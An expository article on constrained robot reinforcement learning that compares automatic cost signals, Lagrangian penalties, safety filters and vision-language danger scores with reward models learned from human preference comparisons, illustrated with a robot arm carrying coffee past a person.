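# Combining automated penalties with human preferences in constrained robot learning

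## Two kinds of feedback and why robots need them kept apart

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to increase a score that measures how well it did. Constrained robot learning also requires the robot to stay within limits on things like contact force, speed and joint angle while it learns its task. Software can check these limits at every moment of training at almost no cost. No sensor measures some other things people want from a robot, such as a motion that looks careful or feels comfortable to someone nearby, so people have to be asked. They answer slowly, and their time costs money. Hybrid methods use both sources and usually keep them separate, turning automatic measurements into penalties or limits and human answers into a score for the robot to increase.

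A robot arm that carries a full cup of coffee past a seated person needs both kinds of feedback. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulated nearly the same scene, in which a seven-jointed arm moves a coffee cup over a cluttered table with a laptop and a person close by. An earlier study with a coffee-carrying arm, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), describes a user who trades off the length of the arm's path, the cup's height above the table and the robot's distance from the user's body.

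### What a sensor can check and what a person must judge

Sensors can detect much of what can go wrong with the cup. A force sensor at the wrist registers a knock against the person or the table. Encoders measure the joint angles, which show when a joint nears the end of its travel. Software can use the same angles to calculate how far the cup has tipped, and a sudden drop in the weight at the wrist would indicate a spill. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks for safe robot learning, uses five kinds of automatic check: hitting an obstacle or entering a hazardous area, exceeding a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with a forbidden limb, and leaving the permitted region.

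Distance and speed are easy to measure, but experiments with people suggest that no single threshold for either can determine whether the pass feels too close or too hurried.

In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walk straight towards 41 seated people, one at a time, at 0.4 m per second. Each participant clicked a mouse to stop the robot at the closest distance that still felt comfortable. People stopped it 31 to 36 cm further away when its arms were stretched out in front than when they were down. The arms reached 45 cm forward, so people kept neither a fixed distance from the robot's body nor a fixed distance from its hands. The closest distance that an estimated 80% of people would accept ranged from 0.88 m to 1.47 m, depending on the arms' posture. Room size affected how comfortable people said they were but had no detectable effect on where they clicked,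 so the clicks missed part of how people judged their comfort.

Choosing the arm's speed is no simpler. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites studies in which people felt less comfortable the faster a robot passed them, which suggests slowing the arm near the person. But in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026), participants rated a robot as more hesitant, weaker and rougher when it slowed down while avoiding them, and the clearance it kept had no strong effect on most of their ratings. Making the cup arm brake beside the chair might well make the pass worse.

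People also differ from one another. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, ran a mock medical evacuation with 61 participants, of whom 31 rode on the robot as casualties and 30 stood by. They scored the safety of each moment with an index between 0 and 1:

safety index = [ (distance − stopping distance − 0.46 m) / (3.7 m − 0.46 m) ]^ρ

The sensors supply everything inside the brackets. The exponent ρ represents the individual's caution, and Pandey and colleagues could obtain it only by fitting the index to questionnaire answers. The index depends heavily on ρ. For a robot standing still 1.2 m away, illustrative ρ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 give indices of 0.48, 0.23 and 0.05, respectively. Participants' roles affected how safe they felt, and those the robot carried felt less safe after repeated trials, although people are usually expected to get used to a machine.

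The distance between the cup and the person involves both kinds of feedback. A camera can measure it, but the person decides how much is enough, and designers who guess that amount can guess wrong. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (2024), a hand-written rule marked the space in front of the operator as bad for the arm to enter. The version learned from people's own examples covered a broader area, which the paper attributes to people wanting the arm further away than the rule kept it.

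People are also poorly placed to judge some things. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed the usual penalties on large motor torques from their simulated robots because a person watching a video cannot see torque. That made sense because they wanted to recover what viewers prefer. On a real arm, somebody would have to restore the check on torque, since a motion that looks graceful can still overload a motor.

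### The two signals in mathematical form

A policy is the robot's rule for choosing what to do. Given a state s (the joint angles, the position of the cup, the place where the person sits), it assigns a probability to each possible action a. The reward r(s, a) is a number that measures how good the step was for the task. The cost signal c(s, a) is a second number, which software computes at the same step to record a violation. It might be 1 for an unwanted contact and 0 otherwise.

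The standard way to put these together is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It asks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

E is the average over many runs under the policy, the sums run over the time steps t, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The cost budget is d. Suppose the arm incurs a cost of 1 on any pass in which it touches the person, and ignore discounting. A budget of 0.01 then allows contact on one pass in a hundred on average, and a budget of 0 allows none. Because the budget applies to an average, it does not guarantee anything about a particular pass. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) also lists stricter forms, including limits that must hold at every step.

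One could instead multiply the cost by a chosen weight and subtract it from the reward, which makes it a penalty. The robot may then accept an occasional bump if a faster pass adds enough reward to outweigh the penalty. Under a constraint, the cost must stay within the budget, however much reward the robot could gain by exceeding it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as separating "what we want" from "what must not happen", and warns that penalties can encourage safe behaviour but rarely guarantee it. In practice, a training program may keep the policy within its budget by adjusting a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, or a safety filter may replace a dangerous action before the robot carries it out.

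Comfort has no formula that a programmer could write into r, so the reward has to come from people. A preference query shows a person two short pieces of behaviour, A and B, and asks which is better. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives each step a score, and the scores over a clip add up to R(A) or R(B). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the answers:

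P(person prefers A to B) = exp R(A) / ( exp R(A) + exp R(B) )

If the two totals are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that the person picks A. The chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers as well as possible. The robot then trains with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the fitted score in place of r.

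The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' totals, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparisons alone cannot determine how much of something is too much. This doesn't matter when ranking two ways of passing the cup, but it matters for a safety budget because d is an amount. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that two sets of costs can rank every pair of runs identically and still have different averages, one within the budget and the other over it. This makes it harder to learn the constraint itself from people, and is a reason to measure contact directly where a sensor can do it.

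### Why safety belongs on the automatic side

A preference answer comes too late to prevent a collision. A person compares clips of motions the robot has already made and picks one, and the robot's behaviour changes only after further training. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. A robot moving at 0.4 m per second, the speed in the approach experiment, covers 1.2 to 2 m in that time. A cost signal that records a contact also comes too late to prevent it, but software can compute the same quantities from where the arm is about to go, within the control loop, and block the step.

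A person could watch the robot live and press a stop button, as participants did in the study by Gao and colleagues. Someone would have to keep watching for as long as the robot trains, and *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) describes the amount of human labour as prohibitive for complex real-world applications.

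The delay can lead to damage when a robot learns by trial and error on real hardware. Gu and colleagues note that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. Preference learning is weakest early in training, when the robot lacks this experience. The first clips in the 2017 experiments came from an untrained policy moving at random, which is harmless in a simulator. With a real arm and hot coffee, the first clips might be the most dangerous of the training run, and they would be recorded before anyone had answered a query. A limit on force or joint angle works from the first step, so it can protect against harm before any human feedback arrives.

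A person comparing segments of behaviour can also easily miss rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 segment in 1,000 contains a contact. A person who makes 500 comparisons sees 1,000 segments, so they can expect to see about one contact and have about a 37% chance of seeing none. At 5 seconds each, the 500 answers take about 42 minutes. An automatic check covers every step of every segment, and over a million segments it would log about 1,000 contacts. Real training runs are long enough for this to matter. Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million simulated steps, and the simulator returned a cost at each one.

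The single contact that the person does see provides little information, because the answer records only that the other clip was better. The reward model cannot learn from it whether the touch, the speed or the tilt of the cup was at fault. Choosing queries cleverly would show people more doubtful segments, and a clumsy early policy would produce more contacts than 1 in 1,000, but contacts become scarce as the robot improves.

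Safety precautions make the shortage worse. In the user study by Merker and colleagues, participants judged simulated motions because it is unsafe to let a real arm execute arbitrary motions without a filter. With a filter, people would see only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model trained only on that tends to overrate behaviour people would reject. Simulation avoids this problem to the extent that people react to a rendered arm passing a rendered person as they would to a real one, which is doubtful for judgements of comfort. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, find that robot data in general also lacks failures. Failures take time to collect and put equipment at risk, and dataset builders tend to filter them out because most robot learning imitates experts.

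Another advantage of a written limit is that people can inspect it and notice if it is a bad one. Anyone can read the permitted force, argue that it is too high for a frail person, and press on the sensor to see whether the arm stops. A reward model is harder to inspect because it consists of a great many fitted numbers. In situations its training data didn't cover, its score is an arbitrary result of the fitting.

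Tian and colleagues compared three learned scoring systems for robot videos with human evaluators. The systems ranked pairs of attempts as the humans did 72 to 77% of the time on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52 to 62% of the time on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a two-armed robot was told to set down a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three systems kept raising their scores. A contact check on the bowl would have flagged the collision however promising the rest of the video looked. This evidence is indirect because none of the systems had learned from people's comparisons of real robot motions, and one relied on GPT-5, a general model from 2025 that newer models have since surpassed. Adding human comparisons might well make the scores more accurate, but only for the kinds of failure that appear in the clips people compare.

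Gao and colleagues make the same distinction for the robot that walks up to people. They want physical safety to remain a separate hard constraint, which depends on geometry, braking and sensor reliability, and they use their comfort distances in addition to it.

### What cheap signals leave out

The main objection to this division of labour is that automatic signals cover only what someone thought to measure. If nobody listed the laptop, the arm can carry the coffee directly above the keyboard and still satisfy the constraint with zero accumulated cost, as long as it touches nothing, stays inside its joint limits and doesn't spill. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the user objects to this path. A person comparing two clips would probably object too, even if nobody had listed laptops beforehand.

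Li and colleagues take the objection further. They argue that even with dedicated engineering, it is too expensive and impractical to write constraints that reflect every safety requirement, and that some requirements, such as avoiding uncomfortable manoeuvres in a car, are matters of opinion. Official standards also leave gaps. Gao and colleagues observe that the ISO standards for driverless industrial trucks and for industrial robots deal with physical hazards but do not define the point at which a permissible approach becomes unacceptable to the person. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish explicit constraints, which have a formula that software can evaluate, from implicit ones, which are too complex for a formula and have to be checked with a function learned from data. On that view, some of what counts as safety will always depend on learned signals.

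This weakens the case for treating the automatic list as complete more than it weakens the case for having a list at all. Once somebody has complained about the laptop, an engineer can mark the space above it as forbidden, and the automatic check then covers every step without further human answers.

A harder problem is that people don't keep the two kinds of feedback separate in their answers. Many people would prefer a hurried pass that stays dry to a calm one that spills coffee, and the reward model would then learn partly about spills, which the tilt check already covers. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises earlier methods for needing an explicit split between task and safety objectives, and treats real preferences as an unknown mixture of several aims. One remedy is to tell people what to look at. When Merker and colleagues named the feature that the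 robot was uncertain about before each set of queries, the answers of their 12 participants recovered the intended reward significantly better. But one participant was unsure how much the named feature should count against the others, and another preferred to balance the features without this guidance. In some simulated settings, guided answers also stopped helping after a while, because they carried no information about how to weigh the named feature against the rest.

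## How automated penalties are measured and enforced

An automated limit needs a way to measure violations and a way to act on the measurements, and either can fail. Detecting contact does little good if the robot still gets more reward by knocking the table than by going around it. Likewise, a strict controller cannot avoid an obstacle that its camera did not detect.

### Where cost signals come from

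Collisions are easiest to measure in a simulator, because the physics engine has to work out which objects touch in order to move them. A real robot has only its sensors and motor currents, so it may not record a collision on a part of the arm without sensors. To enforce a forbidden zone, software only has to compare the robot's position with a region a person has drawn.

Safety standards supply some of the thresholds. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, limits speed to 250 mm per second in the manual mode that people use to program a robot from close by. Its 2025 edition added limits on contact force and pressure from an older specification, ISO/TS 15066. These limits vary by body part, so although a wrist sensor can measure how hard the arm struck someone, the software also needs a way to identify where the person was hit.

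Other checks combine several facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a simulated household robot to find objects and pick them up. Its policy was a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They wrote checks for five hazards:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
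- damaging fragile items near the target
- toppling something precarious, such as a knife at the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The program can recognise contact with a stove from a single moment, and it records a cost of 1 at that step. Other hazards depend on what happened earlier, so the program records the 1 at the last step of the violation. If the arm nudges a knife at step 40 and the knife falls at step 60, the program records the cost at step 60, and the robot has to learn that the mistake was at step 40. Zhang and colleagues leave better ways of linking costs to the steps that caused them for future work.

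A simulator can identify which objects are fragile, but a real kitchen has no such labels. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator's contact flag with a learned one. For each of four groups of tasks, it took 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 without, and trained a small network to predict whether each of the next eight movements would touch an obstacle. On data held back from training, the network ranked a step with contact above a step without contact 91 to 97% of the time. Because the training labels record only whether contact happened, the network cannot distinguish a light brush from a hard blow.

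### Fixed penalties and Lagrange multipliers

A fixed penalty is the simplest way to use a cost signal. Suppose a hurried pass earns a reward of 10 and causes two contacts, while a careful pass earns 6 and causes none. The careful pass scores higher only if the penalty weight is above 2. Doubling the task reward raises this threshold to 4, so the engineer has to search for the weight again. This is especially awkward when the reward is learned from people, because the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary. The robot can also learn to stand still if the penalty is very large.

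A Lagrange multiplier automates the search. The policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, and after each batch of episodes the program updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (C − d))

C is the average cost per episode in the latest batch, d is the cost budget and α is a step size. In this example, d = 5, α = 0.01, λ starts at 0 and the first batch has an average cost of 25. The later costs are invented to show the typical pattern.

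| Batch | Average cost C | C − d | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | +20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 22 | +17 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 16 | +11 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 9 | +4 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 3 | −2 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.49 |

By the end of training, each violation reduces the robot's reward by about half a point, a penalty that nobody had to guess. But the first four batches averaged 18 violations per episode, more than three times the budget, because the penalty starts at zero and rises only after violations have happened. This is tolerable in a simulator but much less so on hardware. The multiplier also keeps rising until violations fall to the budget, so the policy tends to overshoot and then relax, and a large step size can make it oscillate. With a budget of 0, C − d can never be negative, so λ can rise but never fall.

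Adapting the penalty weight λ helps more in longer training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained for 15 to 25 million steps, and their adaptive multiplier gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty they tried that stayed within the same cost limit. *SafeDojo* made only 20 to 100 updates, with α = 0.05 and d = 0.2 on a cost between 0 and 1. At its chosen stopping point the cost was 0.101, and a gap of that size from d lowers λ by only about 0.005 per update. In a short run, the engineer therefore still has to tune the penalty by hand, because the starting value of λ matters a great deal. On one test task, the robot finished without a collision 38% of the time when λ started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2 and 26% when it started at 0.6. When λ started at 0.3, removing the adaptation changed this rate only from 48% to 46%.

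### What a limit on average cost permits

The budget limits only the average number of violations per episode. A budget of 5 therefore allows five violations in every episode, but it also allows 95 episodes with no violations followed by five with 100 each.

Measured results can be just as uneven. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with a standard Lagrangian method and a cost budget of 25. In the easiest setting, 18% of test episodes exceeded the budget and 14% exceeded four times the budget. The average cost could still have been below 25, since these figures imply only that it was at least 15. In the hardest setting, 39.2% of episodes exceeded the budget and 31.6% had a cost above 100. The average there must have been above 31.6, so the policies exceeded the limit on average cost as well. With neural networks and a finite training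 run, the multiplier is not guaranteed to settle at a value that satisfies the constraint.

### SafeVLA's results and ShieldVLA's criticism

SafeVLA is the most prominent attempt to apply this method to a large robot model. Zhang and colleagues compared it with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task success but ignores safety, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the cost from the reward as a penalty. Each cell shows the average cost per test episode and the share of tasks the robot completed.

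| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4, 82% | 4.8, 75% | 1.9, 87% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1, 91% | 7.5, 92% | 0.4, 93% |
| Find and fetch | 43.4, 61% | 18.2, 45% | 8.1, 64% |

The paper reports 83.58% less accumulated cost than FLaRe. This figure is based on the total cost across the three tasks, which falls from 62.8 to 10.3, so the fetching task dominates it. Averaging the three percentage drops instead gives 87%. The reported "+3.85%" in task success is a relative gain, as average success rose from 78% to 81%.

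The comparison with FLaRe overstates the method's advantage, because FLaRe was trained without a penalty for violations. Compared with the penalised version of FLaRe, the method's summed cost is about 66% lower and its average success about 10 points higher, which is still a large improvement. The headline figure also depends heavily on the cost limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 20% of the cost that FLaRe reached in training. A policy that just met this limit would show a reduction of about 80%. The limit allowed about 2.3 violations per episode in the object-finding task. In the fetching task, the trained robot still averaged about eight, which would be far too many around people.

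Some of the stronger evidence comes from test scenes built to make success nearly impossible, where FLaRe accumulated an average cost of 71.7, often through repeated collisions, and SafeVLA accumulated 2.2. But SafeVLA's training scenes had to contain hazards for this to work. When the researchers trained with the same method in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the plain penalty.

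In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object that Lagrangian training continually trades safety against reward. The penalty applies even where the robot is in no danger, which pushes it towards timid behaviour. The limit covers only expected cost, so violations persist. Tayal and Nambi also criticise the method for oscillating and being sensitive to its settings.

Their alternative asks whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything, but no action can save it. To capture this, they define a margin ℓ that is positive in safe states and negative in violations. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a state s is

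V(s) = max over policies of [ min over time of ℓ(sₜ) ]

V is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A network learns to estimate this value for each state and action. Training uses only the task reward where the estimate is comfortably positive, and elsewhere ignores the reward and pushes the policy towards safer actions. The strength of that push is set by a multiplier, which applies only in dangerous states and is still updated in a Lagrangian style against a budget on average cost. Because the value is a learned estimate, Tayal and Nambi describe their safety claims as empirical and offer no formal guarantee.

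The ShieldVLA paper reports 57% less cost than SafeVLA on average across five simulated environments, but the drops in its results table are 51%, 53%, 21%, 39% and 74%, which average about 48%. The average is 57% only if ShieldVLA's cost in a simple simulated-car task was zero, as the paper's text says, but the table lists 1.3. The two smallest drops, 21% and 39%, are on SafeVLA's own benchmark. The reported gain in success of 13 percentage points, which counts only episodes without a violation, matches the table.

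In a further experiment, on a navigation task for a wheeled robot, SafeVLA had a safety cost of 14.6 and succeeded 34% of the time. A Lagrangian penalty that used ShieldVLA's learned safety value had a cost of 7.8 and succeeded 33% of the time. The full ShieldVLA method, which switches between reward and safety objectives, had a cost of 6.9 and succeeded 54% of the time. Most of the safety gain therefore came from a better estimate of danger, and most of the gain in success came from dropping the penalty in safe states. This is only one task in simulation, but it supports the complaint that penalties make robots too cautious more than the complaint that they fail to prevent some violations.

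### Constraints in place of rewards

Engineers who train legged robots face the same weighting problem many times over, because a typical reward adds up terms for pose, speed, effort and falling, each with its own weight. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the reward altogether. Their robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from a random starting pose. They set the reward to zero and described the task through constraints:

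- at the end, each hip angle is within 0.001 radians of its target and each leg's extension within 0.001 m
- at the end, the body is level
- the robot never falls over
- its body never touches the floor
- no hip joint turns faster than 2 radians per second

Each constraint has its own multiplier, so the training program adjusts the balance among them. In simulation, the robot reached the upright pose with this method but not with policies trained on five hand-written rewards. Ishihara and colleagues note that some other reward might have worked. They then ran the policy on the real robot without further training and report that the robot stood up as it had in simulation. This is encouraging evidence that constraints learned in simulation can carry over to hardware, but it covers only one robot and one movement.

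Constraints define what is acceptable, so once the robot satisfies all of them, this method does not favor a smooth way of standing up over a jerky one. Someone who wants the smooth motion has to add another constraint or a reward.

### Ending the episode

Ishihara and colleagues also stopped an episode whenever the robot fell or a hip joint exceeded its speed limit. Termination works as a penalty because the robot loses whatever it could have earned afterwards. If it earns 1 point per step and has 100 steps left, it loses 100 points for a violation, without anyone choosing a weight. An earlier method for legged robots, Constraints as Terminations, relies on this idea. Ishihara and colleagues report that their Lagrangian algorithm learned faster and more stably.

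The effect of ending an episode early depends on the sign of the reward. If the robot loses a point at each step until it finishes, ending the episode 100 steps early saves it 100 points, which gives it an incentive to crash. One environment in *ShieldVLA* could create the same incentive, because the arm's reward at each step is minus its distance from the target and touching the obstacle ends the episode. A bonus for reaching the target gives the arm a reason to keep going, and the paper does not report that the arm learned to crash on purpose, but a designer would want to check for this.

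Ending an episode when a violation occurs limits the episode to one violation of that kind, but cannot prevent that violation. On a real machine, it amounts to an emergency stop after the robot has exceeded the limit. The policy also gets no practice at recovering, because training never continues from the states that follow a mistake.

### Safety filters

A safety filter acts before the movement. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For collision avoidance, h can be the gap between the gripper and an obstacle. The filter takes the action u₀ that the policy proposes and finds the closest action u that meets a condition on how fast the gap may shrink:

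minimise ‖u − u₀‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh

Suppose κ is 2 per second. At a gap of 10 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 20 cm per second, so the filter leaves a proposed approach at 15 cm per second unchanged. At 5 cm the filter slows it to 10 cm per second, and at 1 cm to 2 cm per second. The permitted speed shrinks with the gap, so the gap never reaches zero. Unlike a budget, the filter applies at every moment of every episode, and it works on a policy that someone else has already trained.

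*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a filter, called AEGIS, for vision-language-action models. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the most critical obstacle. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points in space. The software fits one ellipsoid around the points and another around the gripper, and h is the gap between the two.

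Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided that the system has identified the obstacle correctly and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. The proof does not cover the elbow, the forearm or a second obstacle. When cleaning the camera data, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as likely errors. If some of those points belong to the obstacle, part of it sticks out of the ellipsoid and the proof no longer applies.

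*SafeDojo* compares its own system with AEGIS and SafeVLA, with all three starting from the same robot model. Its system trains the policy inside a learned video simulator, using the contact predictor and multiplier described above. The simulated columns average results over 16 tasks with obstacles near the target, and the last column covers 50 trials per method on real robot arms.

| Method | No collision (simulated) | Task done (simulated) | Done without collision (simulated) | Done without collision (real) |
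|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 52.1% | 39.0% | 10% |
| AEGIS filter | 81.5% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | 71.3% | 54.3% | 45.0% | 36% |
| *SafeDojo* | 72.8% | 64.5% | 53.3% | 70% |

In simulation, the robot had the fewest collisions with the filter but also finished the fewest tasks. The filter blocks bad movements without training the policy to take another route, so the arm may stop in front of the obstacle until time runs out. The two trained policies collided more often but finished far more tasks. Despite the proof, collisions occurred in 18.5% of the filtered episodes, so either the proof's assumptions failed or the robot struck something with a part that they don't cover.

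Hu and colleagues report better results for their own filter when using a different robot model, with over 50% better obstacle avoidance and nearly 10% better task success. The difference may come from the choice of model or from uneven tuning, since researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The real-world result also needs caution because each method had only ten attempts at each of five tasks, though the lead over SafeVLA, 35 clean successes to 18, is too big to put down to chance alone. When the researchers moved the simulated obstacles to places not covered in training, the lead over SafeVLA shrank to 0.1 percentage points (49.6% against 49.5%).

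Filters and training can work together. A filter corrects the policy's actions early in training, when the penalty multiplier is still low, and has less to correct once the policy is trained.

### Costs scored by vision-language models

A vision-language model might flag hazards that nobody listed, such as the coffee above the laptop. This would extend automatic checking to the meaning of a scene, but the model's measurements can be wrong.

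Tayal and Nambi use such a model to produce their safety margin. For each camera frame, they ask it separate questions, each answered with a score from 0 to 1. In the navigation tasks, the questions cover how near the closest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it, whether they are touching, how much of it is hidden and how much room is left. They combine the scores into one number, using weights from 2 to 5, and calibrate that number with a single label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened. The label applies to every frame, so harmless frames at the start of an unsafe episode also count as unsafe.

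The scores gave little warning of contact. On frames from just before contact, an 8-billion-parameter model with an improved list of questions ranked dangerous frames above safe ones about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A 2-billion-parameter model with the original questions did no better than guessing. *SafeDojo*'s contact predictor scored above 90% on the same kind of measure. The tests differ, and *SafeDojo*'s figure wasn't restricted to the moments before contact, but the result suggests that training on recorded collisions may work better than asking a general model.

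Even weak scores changed what the robot learned. Tayal and Nambi compared them with a binary signal that recorded only whether the robot collided. On a tabletop reaching task, the binary signal led to a lower cost (1.2 against 3.5) but less success (25% against 45%). On a fetching task, it led to a higher cost (7.1 against 5.5) but more success (60% against 49%). With a graded score, the robot can learn that it is getting close before it hits anything, but this comparison doesn't show that graded scores make robots safer in general.

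Tetteh and Fleming tested whether such scores anticipate collisions. They used CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well a picture matches text. From descriptions of good driving, they computed a bonus that they added to the reward. From descriptions of danger, such as a car about to crash into a barrier, they computed a score that they averaged over a batch and added to the multiplier update.

With CLIP, the share of episodes with a cost above four times the budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest driving setting. It rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting and barely changed in the middle setting and on a separate benchmark. Part of the gain in the hardest setting may come from cars that did less, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and hardly any reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Two repeats of the same set-up also differed by about 8 percentage points, so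 the size of the 12-point improvement is uncertain.

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP scores gave advance warning of contact by examining the 1 to 40 steps before each contact on a simulated race track. None of the scores rose over those steps. The scores ranked steps before a contact above other steps 15% to 50% of the time, so they predicted collisions less well than a count of elapsed steps, which did so 51% to 61% of the time. The track is limited as a test because no policy completed even one stage of it, and the researchers did not measure warning time in the driving settings where the safety gain appeared.

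This system averaged the danger score over a batch of 20,000 steps, which discards the order of events. Models newer than CLIP may well predict crashes, but their warnings would be lost in the same average. The score also had very little weight, never contributing more than 0.005 to an update in which the gap between cost and budget was typically about 15. A danger score can help prevent a particular collision only if it affects the reward or the action at the step where the danger appears.

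## How human comparisons become a reward, and what they cost

Penalties, constraints and filters can keep an arm from knocking the table, but they leave many acceptable ways to carry the coffee. Human comparisons are a way to choose among them. Christiano and colleagues established the basic procedure in 2017. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons people must make, and many later methods build on PEBBLE.

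### One round of the loop

Training with PEBBLE goes as follows:

1. The robot explores on its own. It earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has visited before, so that the first clips show more than random twitching.
2. The program selects pairs of short clips from the robot's recorded experience.
3. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, or marks the two as equal.
4. The program fits three reward models to all the answers so far.
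5. It uses the new models to rescore every recorded step.
6. The robot trains on the rescored steps and records new ones, and the program returns to step 2.

Lee and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator. On a real arm, the bonus in step 1 would also reward hard collisions and overextended joints, so automatic limits would have to be active from the start.

In step 4, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a predicted probability that the person chooses each clip. The cross-entropy loss then measures how wrong the prediction was. For a single answer, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability predicted for the clip the person chose.

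Suppose a reward model scores a hurried pass at 2 points and a calm pass at 1 point, which implies a 27% chance that the person prefers the calm one. The person picks the calm pass, so the prediction error is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. With a step size of 0.5, the update adds 0.37 points to the calm pass and subtracts 0.37 from the hurried one.

| | Hurried pass | Calm pass | Predicted chance of "calm" | Loss |
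|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.00 | 1.00 | 27% | 1.31 |
| After one update | 1.63 | 1.37 | 43% | 0.84 |
| After two updates | 1.35 | 1.65 | 57% | 0.56 |

Real training adjusts the network's weights rather than the totals directly, so one answer also changes the scores of other clips that resemble these two. This lets a few hundred answers provide scores for millions of steps, but it can also make many of those scores wrong.

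The rescoring in step 5 takes no human time. Suppose the reward model gave a fast swing of the arm +1 when it was recorded, and later answers lowered that score to −1. Without rescoring, the robot would keep learning from the old +1. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but the robot then needs far more practice. On a simulated four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that rescoring improved walking significantly and that the initial exploration improved it further. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues' updated version of the 2017 method, which uses a different learning algorithm, did not match that algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers.

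### What an answer costs

In *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), five people compared videos of a walking robot, taking about 7 seconds per answer. The table below applies that speed to label budgets from PEBBLE and from *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method that builds on PEBBLE. In most of these experiments, the answers came from a scripted teacher, a program that compares clips using the task's true reward.

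| Simulated task | Method | Answers | Source of answers | Time at 7 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, backflip | PEBBLE | 50 | People | 6 minutes |
| Two-legged robot, natural walk | PEBBLE | 200 | People | 23 minutes |
| Running | *STAR* | 100 | Scripted teacher | 12 minutes |
| Four-legged walking | *STAR* | 1,000 | Scripted teacher | 1.9 hours |
| Four-legged walking | PEBBLE | 1,400 | Scripted teacher | 2.7 hours |
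| Arm, sweeping an object | *STAR* | 4,000 | Scripted teacher | 7.8 hours |

These times are probably too low for the scripted tasks, because a person makes mistakes that the program does not. Longer clips also take more time to watch, but in a test with a scripted teacher, the reward model learned more from comparing them than from comparing single steps, probably because longer clips provide more context. Lee and colleagues showed people 1-second clips and needed at most an hour of their time.

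Some queries take a person's time and yield no preference. In a study by Kadokawa and colleagues, five participants each answered 105 queries about which of two walks was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. When the two walks were almost equally close, participants answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time even on difficult pairs, and always right on the easiest ones. Judgements of comfort, unlike these comparisons, have no correct answer, so disagreement between people would add to the errors.

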